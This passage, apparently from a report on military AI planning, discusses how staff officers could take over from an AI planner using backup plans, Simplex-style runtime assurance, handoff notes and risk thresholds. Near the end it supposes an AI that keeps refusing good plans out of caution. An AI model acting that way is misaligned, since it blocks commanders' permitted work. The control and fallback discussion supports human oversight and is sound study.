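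The staff will find errors more easily by comparing the factual assumptions behind the plans than by comparing whole plans, because two good plans for the river may look nothing alike. If the officers estimate that the reserve needs ninety minutes to drive to the ford and the AI estimates an hour, at least one of them is wrong, and someone can drive the route to check.

The spare plan takes the most work to maintain because it goes out of date. By the second day the battalions will have moved to where the AI's plan sent them, and a human plan that started from their old positions may no longer work. Someone has to adjust it every few hours and confirm that the brigade could still switch to it. Otherwise, the plan only shows what the staff would have done when they wrote it.

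Teachers at staff colleges have been looking for ways to get officers to use AI more. During 2024 and 2025, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a few students a language model in four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that the students used it mostly for mission analysis and less in later steps, often because they preferred to talk to each other. Chapa and Cantu recommend that planning teams compare their analysis with the AI's in every phase and build its output into set checkpoints.

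Comparing plans at every step fits with parallel planning if the officers write their own version before each comparison. Even so, a team that sees the AI's mission analysis on the first morning will build its courses of action on it, and the two plans will no longer be independent. Step-by-step comparison is a good way to teach, but a staff that wants a check or a spare plan should wait to compare until it has chosen its own course of action.

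### What it costs in staff hours

Nobody has published a measurement of how much staff time parallel planning takes, but a rough estimate is possible for a division. Its two planning cells have 14 posts in total, which at 12 hours each provide 168 hours of planners' time a day. The estimate assumes that 30 problems a day need staff work, that a crew of four takes an hour to work through each by hand, like the captain's team in Las Vegas, and that comparing the result with the AI's takes another half hour.

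| Arrangement | People | Hours a day | Compared with the planners' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full second team that plans everything by hand | 14 | 168 | 100% |
| A rotating cell that plans one operation by hand | 5 | 60 | 36% |
| A crew that plans one problem in ten by hand | 4 | 18 | 11% |

The full second team produces the best backup plan because it can keep the plan up to date. But divisions already struggle to fill their planning posts, and a team of 14 could not plan everything by hand if the AI had greatly increased the volume of work. This arrangement makes most sense as a temporary measure, such as when a headquarters brings in a new model and does not yet know where it fails.

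In a rotating cell, officers leave their normal work for a week and plan a whole operation by hand. If the five places rotate among the 14 planners, each serves about one week in three. If they rotate among 60 officers from all the sections, each serves about one week in twelve, and many more people in the headquarters learn how the parts of a plan fit together. The cell can also keep one contingency plan current, such as the branch for an enemy crossing upstream.

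Planning a sample of problems takes the least work of the options and gives the best measure of how well the staff plans. Three problems a day make about 90 a month, enough to show roughly how often the staff's plans would have worked and whether that is changing. Someone should draw the problems at random, because a busy crew will otherwise choose the easy ones. Small problems are poor practice for a campaign, however, because an officer could get very good at routing a tanker without ever having to fit fuel, artillery and the reserve into one plan.

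A rotating cell and a sample together would take 78 staff hours a day. That is nearly half of the planners' hours, but only about 1 percent of the working hours in a headquarters of 580 people. Whether the headquarters can staff both depends on other sections lending people.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Practice won't make up for missing people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. Without Maven, those 20 could do 1 percent of the work at the 2003 rate, or 2 percent if training made each of them twice as productive. To do even a tenth of the work at the 2003 rate, the corps would need 200 people.

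The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from a war and the other from a much later corps headquarters, and staff who lost Maven today might still have better databases and communications than their predecessors. Even if those tools made them ten times as productive, 90 percent of the work would go undone. The commander would have to choose the most important targets and leave the rest, and units that had been receiving targets steadily would have to find more of their own.

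A loss of speed can also leave a gap, as in planning air strikes. The US military takes about 72 hours to turn targets into a detailed order for each day's flights. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that AI could speed up steps that now take 60 of those hours. For example, assigning aircraft to missions takes people 12 to 18 hours and might take a few with AI. AI could also handle late changes. People can work through only the simplest of these, because late changes force so many others.

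Suppose an air headquarters uses AI to cut its planning process from 72 hours to 24, then loses the AI at noon on Monday. The orders it has already issued run out at noon on Tuesday. If the staff starts again by hand and needs the full 72 hours, the next full order will be ready at noon on Thursday, two days after the last one runs out. In practice the staff would repeat Tuesday's flights or send out a rough plan, if it had decided in advance how to do so. It would also need enough people to run the old process. A dissertation that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite found that the process was already short of people before anyone proposed cuts.

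### The case for smaller headquarters

The US military may well cut staffs anyway, and there are good reasons to. In a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that the roughly 200-year-old American staff system is too slow now that software can act in milliseconds. They want smaller command groups that use AI to decide faster than China's. Richards and Arrington add that a small headquarters is harder to find because it can spread out more easily and gives off fewer radio signals.

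This second argument bears directly on whether people could take over planning from an AI. A headquarters of 580 people may have plenty of planners able to do so, but they cannot if a missile hits the command post first. A smaller staff with fewer such planners could be worth accepting if it is much more likely to survive.

Richards and Arrington also acknowledge that cutting staff can make a headquarters less resilient, since having several people who can do the same job helps it cope when its links fail or it loses a section chief in a crisis. They would mainly cut the work of producing information, such as combining intelligence reports, and keep most of the people who coordinate it and answer for it. They propose that the Pentagon test this in one headquarters first.

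Their dividing line is sensible while the AI works but less safe when it stops. The officer who coordinates supply and artillery needs somebody to provide the fuel figures, and the people who used to do that will have gone. A single supply planner also has to sleep, so if the AI fails at two in the morning, the section will have one tired officer or nobody to take over the planning. The Army would therefore need to run the trial headquarters without its AI for several days, at different staff sizes, before copying it elsewhere.

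Some of the planners could leave the command post but stay in the army, as a reserve at a rear base. The reserve could help a forward headquarters after a software crash, or when its commander stops trusting the AI, because the network would still work. It could not help a brigade whose links were jammed, so the forward staff must be able to produce at least a rough plan alone. The reserve can help with the volume of planning once the link returns.

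Armies have cut headquarters staffs before and then needed the people back. Developing experienced planners takes longer than reversing a cut on paper. War on the Rocks' *The Next Task Force Smith* recalls that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced a 15 percent cut to all military headquarters staffs on 10 September 2001 and quietly dropped it days later. It adds that the effects of earlier reductions soon showed in the campaigns that followed.

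### Where expert planners come from

The smaller staff that Richards and Arrington want would have more expertise per officer. But today's experts started as juniors, often doing the work that AI would now take over. A lieutenant who adds up fuel reports for a year learns which battalion always exaggerates and how much fuel a counterattack really uses. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that generations of officers learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they were told. An officer who receives a finished estimate from an AI has fewer chances to learn this by being caught out.

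CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) introduces Probasco's Foreign Affairs essay on how growing use of AI could affect human judgement as the Pentagon brings it into training as well as operations. There is still little direct evidence about officers. Her earlier paper with Mikolic-Torreira cites studies in which people who left more of their thinking to AI scored lower on critical thinking. This correlation may arise because people who dislike thinking hard are quicker to hand it over. In the trial with programmers, those helped by an AI learned less about an unfamiliar tool, which is stronger evidence of cause, though the trial did not study soldiers.

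A more specific concern is that the Marine students turned to the AI most when working outside their own field. An Army artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu that he was much keener to use it when an exercise made him a supply or information planner. This was reasonable because he expected the AI to know the basics of an unfamiliar job. But he would also have learned most from doing that job himself, and he would have had trouble noticing the AI's mistakes in it. A newly commissioned lieutenant would have the same problems in almost every subject, because almost all of them are unfamiliar.

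Cutting junior posts would make the shortage worse, after a delay. Suppose an army needs 100 expert planners, each serving ten years, so it must replace ten a year. If it takes four years in junior posts to train one, the army needs 40 such posts, and more if some officers leave. If AI lets the army cut those posts to ten, it will train two or three experts a year and can sustain only about 25 experts. Hardly anyone will notice in the first few years, because most of the old experts will still be there. The AI may also be improving fast enough to make the loss of experts look harmless.

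An army could avoid this by treating some junior planning as training, even when the AI does it better. Lieutenants could fill most places in the crew that plans a sample of problems by hand, with one experienced officer to explain what went wrong. The lieutenants could also look for flaws in an AI's plan. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to push AI models to failure in training, so that they see the models' limits before relying on them in an operation.

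The sample alone would not give lieutenants enough practice. A lieutenant who spent an hour and a half on one problem a day, 200 days a year, would get 300 hours of practice a year. Hawley and Mares cite 5,000 hours for becoming an entry-level expert in a complex skill. If planning takes anything like that long, the lieutenant would need almost 17 years. Lieutenants would also need long spells in the rotating cell, planning exercises at school, and postings to units that still plan by hand.

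## The price of plans that people can take over, in chess and in flight control

Training planners takes years, but a headquarters can also make it easier for officers to take over from its AI by changing what the AI plans. It could choose plans that the officers could carry on alone, and accept worse performance while the AI is working. Nobody has published a measurement of that loss for military plans. Researchers have measured something close to it in chess, and aircraft engineers have long used a rule that keeps a machine in conditions its backup can handle.

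### Chess with a partner who might move next

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, made chess programs of very different strength share a game. The strong one was Leela, a superhuman open-source program. The weak one was Maia, which imitates human players. The version they used was weaker than about four in five users of the chess site Lichess.

In one version of the game, each side had a strong and a weak program that could not consult each other, and a fair coin decided before every move which of them would make it. Suppose Leela, the strong program, gives up a rook for an attack that wins only if its side finds the next five moves exactly. Leela would find all five, but it gets to play all five only one time in 32. If Maia, the weak program, finds each right move 40 percent of the time, the attack succeeds in about 17 percent of games, and in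 the rest the side has lost a rook for nothing. A quieter move that leaves several good ways to continue would serve the team better. Human players run into the same problem, since they often copy a move that a program recommends and then can't follow it up.

The other version was "hand and brain", a game that people also play. The strong program, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one, the hand, decides which knight to move and where. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain with a weaker partner, he often chooses a move that suits the partner instead of the best move.

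Hamade and colleagues built three programs that allow for the weak partner:

- The *tree* program searches ahead using only Maia's own judgement of moves and positions, so it expects Maia-like play from everyone. It contains nothing from Leela.
- The *expector* program considers who might make the next two moves. Each could fall to a strong or a weak player, which gives four equally likely combinations, and the program picks the move with the best average chance of winning across them. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
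- The *attuned* program is a copy of Leela with extra training on games in which Leela and Maia played as a team.

All three beat Leela when each had Maia as a partner. The expector program did best in the coin-toss games, with 66.5 percent of the points, and the tree program did best in hand and brain, with about 60 percent. In ordinary chess against Leela, without partners, the expector program scored 14 percent and the tree program 0.5 percent. The new programs were much weaker players than Leela but better teammates. Weakness alone did not explain their success as teammates, because a team with Maia in both roles lost to Leela's team.

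The researchers also scored each move by how much it lowered a side's chance of winning. In the coin-toss games, the expector program lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner. That improvement of 0.84 points is four times the expector program's extra loss.

Some of that gain would not carry over to a headquarters, because the gap between the two weak players came partly from traps. The expector program chose positions in which the opponents' Maia was likely to blunder, and the attuned program did not measurably help its own partner's next move. An enemy brigade may have no such weak player to trap. The expector program also helped its own partner, so not all of the benefit came from traps, but four to one is probably too generous for a headquarters.

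The weak partner mattered most in positions that were nearly won, because its mistakes could lose the most there. A brigade whose AI is winning the battle at the river may likewise have more to lose from a handover than one already falling back.

### Which partner the program expects

Programs built to partner a stronger version of Maia also worked with the weaker one, but those built for the weaker version sometimes failed with the stronger. Hamade and colleagues suspect that programs built for the weakest partner took more risks to set traps that better players did not fall for. They also paired the expector program with imitations of 23 individual players, giving it only a generic model of someone at roughly each player's level. It still beat Leela with 18 of them, but its median score fell to 53.3 percent.

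The programs built for Maia lost when paired with a weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. This partner was as strong as Maia but played in a different style. An AI that writes plans for "an average staff" may therefore get less benefit than one that knows its actual staff, and its model of the staff could become outdated when the plans officer changes. If the AI has to guess, it may be safer to design plans for competent officers and avoid anything clever.

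These experiments had no human players. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) paired 21 club players with an ordinary, mid-level Maia in hand-and-brain games, so it can't show whether people do better with a program designed for them.

### What notes and explanations can fix

The chess programs could leave their partners only the position, but an AI planner could also leave notes. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested how much such notes help when one AI programmer takes over another's half-finished work. They interrupted 75 software repairs at 181 points, such as just after the first edit, and gave the successor either the files alone or the files with a record of what had happened. The record was a complete log, a free-form summary or a form with fixed fields.

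Each of the three records cut the successor's typical effort by 20 to 59 percent but raised the success rate less. One model finished 46 percent of the tasks with the files alone and 51 to 53 percent with a record, while a weaker one went from 34 percent to between 44 and 49. Successors with only the files worked hardest when they took over just after the first programmer had reacted to a failed test, because they could not see what had failed or why the code had changed. A staff would probably struggle in the same way if it took over from an AI that had just begun to change its plan after a setback.

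The complete log usually gave the best results, but it made the starting instructions about 87,000 characters long, compared with 10,000 for the form. An AI reads that in moments, but an officer would need an hour, and the brigade needs to know within that hour which movements to stop. A one-page form listing what has changed, what the AI has checked and what it is unsure of would be more useful to the officer, with the log kept for questions.

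Successors may also do better when their predecessor thinks as they do. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that after seeing as little as a fifth of a stronger model's reasoning, a small model could solve problems it had previously failed. But *Reasoning Relay* (2025), which had models continue each other's half-finished mathematics, found that this often worked within one family of models but could not be relied on across families.

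Getting an AI to explain itself can also make it less accurate. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found that a model trained to write easily checked solutions to school mathematics problems got fewer right than one trained only to be correct, a loss known as the "legibility tax". This loss may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) left the problem-solving model unchanged and trained a second one to rewrite its solutions, which made them easier to check without lowering accuracy.

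Rewriting an order, however, doesn't change where it sends the reserve, just as rewriting a solution doesn't change its answer. If half the reserve is on the wrong bank when the AI stops, a clear explanation of why it went there will not bring it back. Good notes can make a plan easier to understand, but only a different plan can keep the staff out of a position they can't handle. Hamade and colleagues accordingly define an understandable move as one that a weaker player can follow up effectively, whether or not anyone can explain it.

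### Simplex, a rule for staying within reach of the backup

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the engineers' version of this idea, called the Simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller runs a machine because it performs better, while a simple one that engineers have proved safe stands by. A third component monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

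Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they check that its output is in order, and run the slow one whenever the check fails or the fast one takes too long. The user always gets a correct list and usually gets it quickly.

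Nobody can check a steering command in this way because its effects lie in the future, so Simplex checks whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. If not, Simplex rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts the command without proof that it is correct. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, in which a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, backs up the sophisticated flight software. The aircraft should fly only in conditions where the simpler controller could keep it stable.

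A staff could borrow this question. Doing so would partly answer Bainbridge's doubts about people checking computers, because officers at the river would only have to work out whether they could still defend the crossing if the AI stopped while the reserve was on its way north. That is much easier than working out whether sending the reserve north is the best move, although they still need to know how long the drive back takes.

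Engineers usually write the limit as

*x'Px* ≤ 1.

Here *x* is a column of numbers that measure how far the machine is from its target, such as its errors in height and speed. *x'* is the same numbers written as a row, and *P* is a table of weights. Multiplying them gives a single number, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the states where that number is below 1 as the recoverable ones. Engineers choose *P* so that the number keeps falling once the simple controller takes over, so a machine in a recoverable state stays in one and returns to its target.

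With only one number, the condition becomes *px*² ≤ 1. Suppose an aircraft should hold a certain height, and the simple controller can correct any error up to 100 metres. Then *p* is 1/10,000. An error of 50 metres gives 0.25, which is safe, 100 metres gives 1, which is the limit, and 120 metres gives 1.44, which is more than the controller can correct. With two or more numbers, the weights also account for their combined effect. If an aircraft is 80 metres too low, the controller may be able to recover it from level flight but not from a steep descent.

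The computer has to switch before the aircraft reaches the limit. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), engineers commonly set the switching point by taking the limit and subtracting the furthest the machine could move between two checks. If the limit is 100 metres, the aircraft can drift 10 metres a second and the computer checks once a second, it should switch at 90 metres. Foo compares waiting for the limit to braking a car just before it hits a wall, in slides on Sha's 2001 paper (both are titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*).

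### A rescue over Arizona

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use Auto GCAS as a main example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, their introduction to such methods.

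With Auto GCAS on the F-16, the pilot is the complex controller and the computer is the simple backup. The computer has one manoeuvre, a roll and pull-up. It continually calculates where that manoeuvre would take the aircraft if it began now, rather than looking up a fixed limit, and starts it when the predicted path comes within a margin of the terrain.

A headquarters could do something similar. Every hour, the AI or an officer could check what would happen if the staff took over then and used the contingency plan. If the reserve could no longer reach the upstream ford in time, the staff would learn of the problem while the AI was still there to fix it. Such forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they reach, as Hobbs and colleagues warn about aircraft. A brigade's forecasts would have to reach much further than an F-16's, because a brigade takes hours to recover and an F-16 takes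 seconds.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to aircraft that land vertically. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that checks at each step that a safe way out still exists, so no one has to prove the backup safe in advance. In a case study, this version prevented collisions among F-16s even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. It is closer to the situation in a headquarters, since no one can prove a human staff safe either.

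### What the limit costs

Any such limit prevents the complex controller from doing some things it could have done safely. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 40 metres from speeds of up to 72 kilometres an hour. If its backup system can brake only half as hard, the speed limit at that distance falls to about 51 kilometres an hour. The car then has to approach every obstacle about 29 percent more slowly, even if the backup never acts.

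The same reasoning applies to a brigade with a weak staff. Its AI would have to keep the reserve closer to the centre and avoid tight timetables, because the officers could recover from fewer positions. With practice at planning, they could recover from more, and the AI could do more. So a commander who complains that understandable plans waste the AI's abilities has a reason to train the staff.

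Cautious mathematics adds to these losses by ruling out some safe states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a spring whose position and speed must each stay between −1 and 1. The oval that their formula marks as safe covers only about 69 percent of those combinations. Some of the rest are dangerous, but others are safe, such as a weight at rest at position 0.95, which the controller would bring back without breaking either limit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still describes fixed limits of this kind as needing little computation to check but too cautious for many real machines.

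Pilots also noticed the drawback, because they fly low on purpose and would not tolerate a system that kept pulling them up. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived at the ground and pulled out when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would accept a rescue that began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller margins for low flying, or turn the system off. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make most of them turn it off. Commanders would likely be just as impatient with an AI that kept refusing good plans in case it failed.

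According to Foo, Sha expected the limit to have little effect in most machines because the simple controller can usually keep the machine stable over a wider range than the complex one. Engineers design the simple controller with that aim. People planning by hand might also cope with a wide range of situations, but they plan slowly, which narrows that range in a fast battle.

### Choosing between two plans

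Whether the commander should choose a simpler plan over the AI's best one depends on how likely the brigade is to lose its AI. Suppose the AI's plan is worth *a* if the AI lasts and *a'* if the brigade loses it partway through, and the simpler plan is worth *b* or *b'* in the same two cases. The AI's plan is better if the AI lasts, so *a* is greater than *b*, but the simpler plan is better if the brigade loses it, so *b'* is greater than *a'*.

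If the chance of losing the AI is *q*, the AI's plan is worth (1 − *q*)*a* + *qa'* on average, and the simpler plan (1 − *q*)*b* + *qb'*. The simpler plan is better when

*q*(*b'* − *a'*) > (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*).

The left side is what the simpler plan saves after a loss, multiplied by the chance of one. The right side is its performance cost, multiplied by the chance that the AI lasts. Solving for *q* gives

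*q* > (*a* − *b*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*b'* − *a'*)).

Suppose the AI's plan is worth 100 if the AI keeps working and 20 if it stops, while a simpler plan is worth 90 and 70. The simpler plan is then worth 10 points less if the AI keeps working and 50 more if it stops, so it is the better choice when the chance of the AI stopping is above 10 / (10 + 50), or one in six. These values are invented, but the threshold always depends on those two differences.

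| Case | *a* | *a'* | *b* | *b'* | Simpler plan is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 20 | 90 | 70 | 17% |
| The simpler plan costs twice as much | 100 | 20 | 80 | 70 | 29% |
| The staff can rescue more of the AI's plan | 100 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 33% |
| The staff runs even the simpler plan badly | 100 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 33% |
| Losing the AI means losing the brigade | 100 | −100 | 90 | 70 | 6% |

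A simpler plan is less useful to a very good staff, which can take over the AI's more complex plan anyway, and to a very bad staff, which can't run either plan. An army therefore can't make up for neglected training just by telling its AI to write simpler plans.

The threshold applies to the whole time the plan is running, so longer plans face more risk. If a brigade has a 7 percent chance of losing its AI on any day, and the days are independent, the chance of a loss during a three-day defence is about 20 percent. That is above the threshold of one in six, although the risk on any single day is far below it. Losses of a few minutes shouldn't count, since a staff can wait those out.

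The chess results fit the formula, but they come from an extreme case. The weak partner made half the moves on average, while a headquarters might lose its AI once in a campaign or never. Leela won easily with no weak partner, and might still have come out ahead if the weak partner had made one move in twenty. Hamade and colleagues compared only the fair coin with ordinary chess, so we know only that the break-even point lies somewhere between the two.

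An army could estimate the four values in exercises by running each plan twice, once with the AI on throughout and once with it cut off halfway. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns against leaving out comparisons, because people with AI may do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. An exercise that showed only that officers planned better with their AI would therefore not measure the loss in performance. If hand-made plans fall as far short of the AI's as they did at Nellis, *b* will be well below 90 unless the AI also writes the simpler plan.

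### Running the simpler plan or holding it ready

The brigade could follow the AI's plan and keep the simpler one ready as a contingency, so the commander doesn't have to choose between them at the start. This has smaller drawbacks than following the simpler plan every day, but it still has some.

The brigade has to hold back the forces that the contingency plan would need. If the simpler defence depends on a company at the central road junction, the AI can't send that company to the far bank, even for an attack that would probably succeed. Commanders already keep reserves against surprises, so this restriction is only partly new. But the better the AI predicts the enemy, the more wasteful the waiting company may seem, and the harder it will be to justify keeping it there.

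Keeping the contingency plan up to date also takes time. If two officers spend 40 minutes on it every four hours, that is eight staff hours a day for one plan. They also have to tell the battalions about each change, because a battalion can't switch to a plan it doesn't know about when the radios are jammed.

Suppose all this lowers the value of the AI's plan from 100 to 95, and a brigade that switches after losing the AI ends up with 60. That is less than the 70 it would have had by following the simpler plan from the start, because it has to change direction in the middle of a fight. With the earlier values for the other two choices, the best one depends on *q*:

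| Chance of losing the AI | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 11% | The AI's plan alone |
| 11% to 33% | The AI's plan, with the simpler one held ready |
| Above 33% | The simpler plan from the start |

When *q* is one in six, where the original two plans were equal at about 87 points, holding the simpler one ready yields about 89. This gain depends on the officers keeping the contingency plan up to date. If they let it go stale and switching to it is worth only 25 points, holding it ready is never the best choice at any value of *q*.

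The staff also needs a rule for handing control back to the AI. In a machine, a controller that keeps switching back and forth can wear out parts, so engineers often make the backup hold control until it has met a set condition. If a brigade's link returns for ten minutes, its staff could likewise keep control until the AI has caught up on what they have done and the commander has approved its return.

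### An enemy who picks the moment

So far *q* has been a fixed chance, which is reasonable for a software crash. But an enemy who can jam the link will try to do so when that would do the most damage.

Suppose the AI's plan moves the reserve across the river and back, leaving it split between the banks for six of the 72 hours. If the brigade loses its AI during those six hours, the plan is worth 20. If it loses the AI at any other time, the plan is worth 65, almost as much as the simpler plan's 70. A crash at a random time has a one in twelve chance of falling in those six hours, so *a'* averages about 61, and the simpler plan is better only if *q* exceeds 53 percent. But if the enemy can see the reserve crossing and jams the link at that moment, *a'* is 20 and the threshold falls back to one in six. The AI's plan may therefore be sensible if the risk is a random crash, but reckless against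 an enemy who can time the jamming.

The commander's choice also affects whether the enemy jams. Jamming hurts the enemy too, since it reveals where the jammers are and can disrupt the enemy's own radios. Suppose that harm is equivalent to 30 points, and the enemy gains whatever the brigade loses. The enemy would then jam the AI's plan, because doing so at the right moment takes away 80 points, but would leave the link alone under the simpler plan, where jamming takes away only 20. The brigade would end up with 20 points under the AI's plan and 90 under the simpler one.

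This assumes that the enemy knows which kind of plan the brigade is following and can jam on time, which often won't be true. Either way, a brigade's past outages are a poor guide to *q*, because most of them happened when no one was trying to cause them. The commander needs to ask intelligence officers what the enemy could do to the link during the worst six hours of the plan, and could ask the AI to shorten that period or hide the crossing.

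Commanders are most likely to lose trust in an AI just after its plan has gone wrong, when units are out of position and casualties are coming in. They are therefore likely to decide to take over at one of the worst times to do so.

### Unknown limits and disputed values

Simplex works because engineers can write down how an aircraft responds to its controls and don't have to account for an opponent. No one can write down *P* for a brigade, because whether it can recover from having its reserve on the far bank depends on the enemy, the mud, and how tired the drivers are.

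Even in machines, damage can change how the system responds, so the old limit may no longer be safe (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018). *RSimplex* adds a monitor that estimates how far the machine's behaviour has departed from the model, and switches to a more robust backup when the gap grows too large. A staff could watch for similar signs. If columns keep taking 90 minutes over moves that should take an hour, the staff's estimate of what is recoverable is too optimistic, and it should pull the reserve in before anything fails.

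But Wang and colleagues assume that the sensors work, that failures don't come too close together, and that engineers know how large the errors can get. An enemy can violate all three assumptions at the same time.

Foo notes that Sha suggested finding the limit by experiment where engineers have no good model, as in some chemical plants. Armies could do that in exercises by cutting off the AI with the brigade in different positions. If most staffs hold the crossing when the reserve starts at the road junction, and few do when the river splits the reserve, planners have a rough limit without any mathematics. Its accuracy would depend on how skilled the officers playing the enemy were.

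A strict rule against unrecoverable states would also be unworkable. Any force crossing a river is split for a while, so the rule would forbid every counterattack across the river. Commanders can instead limit how long the brigade stays in such a state and make sure they know when it starts and ends.

Like war, chess has an opponent, but both players see the whole board, so Maia could start from any position. A staff taking over from an AI must first find out where its units are and what they are doing, so the chess results probably understate its difficulties. However, officers can ask the AI questions before they lose it, and they can practise together.

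People can disagree about the values even when they agree on the facts. A division commander with another brigade in reserve may accept a risk that the brigade's own commander would not. One officer may count only whether the crossing holds, while another may count the soldiers lost in holding it. In the table, changing the value of losing the brigade from 20 to −100 cut the threshold from 17 percent to 6 percent.

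Officers don't need to agree on exact values to use the formula. Suppose they agree that the simpler plan is worth 5 to 20 points less while the AI works and 30 to 100 points more if it stops. The threshold then lies somewhere between 5 and 40 percent. If intelligence officers think the enemy is more likely than not to cut the link, the brigade should use the simpler plan whichever values in those ranges are right. If they put the chance at 15 percent, the choice depends on the exact values, and the commander has to settle them before the AI starts planning, or the AI will follow values that nobody chose.
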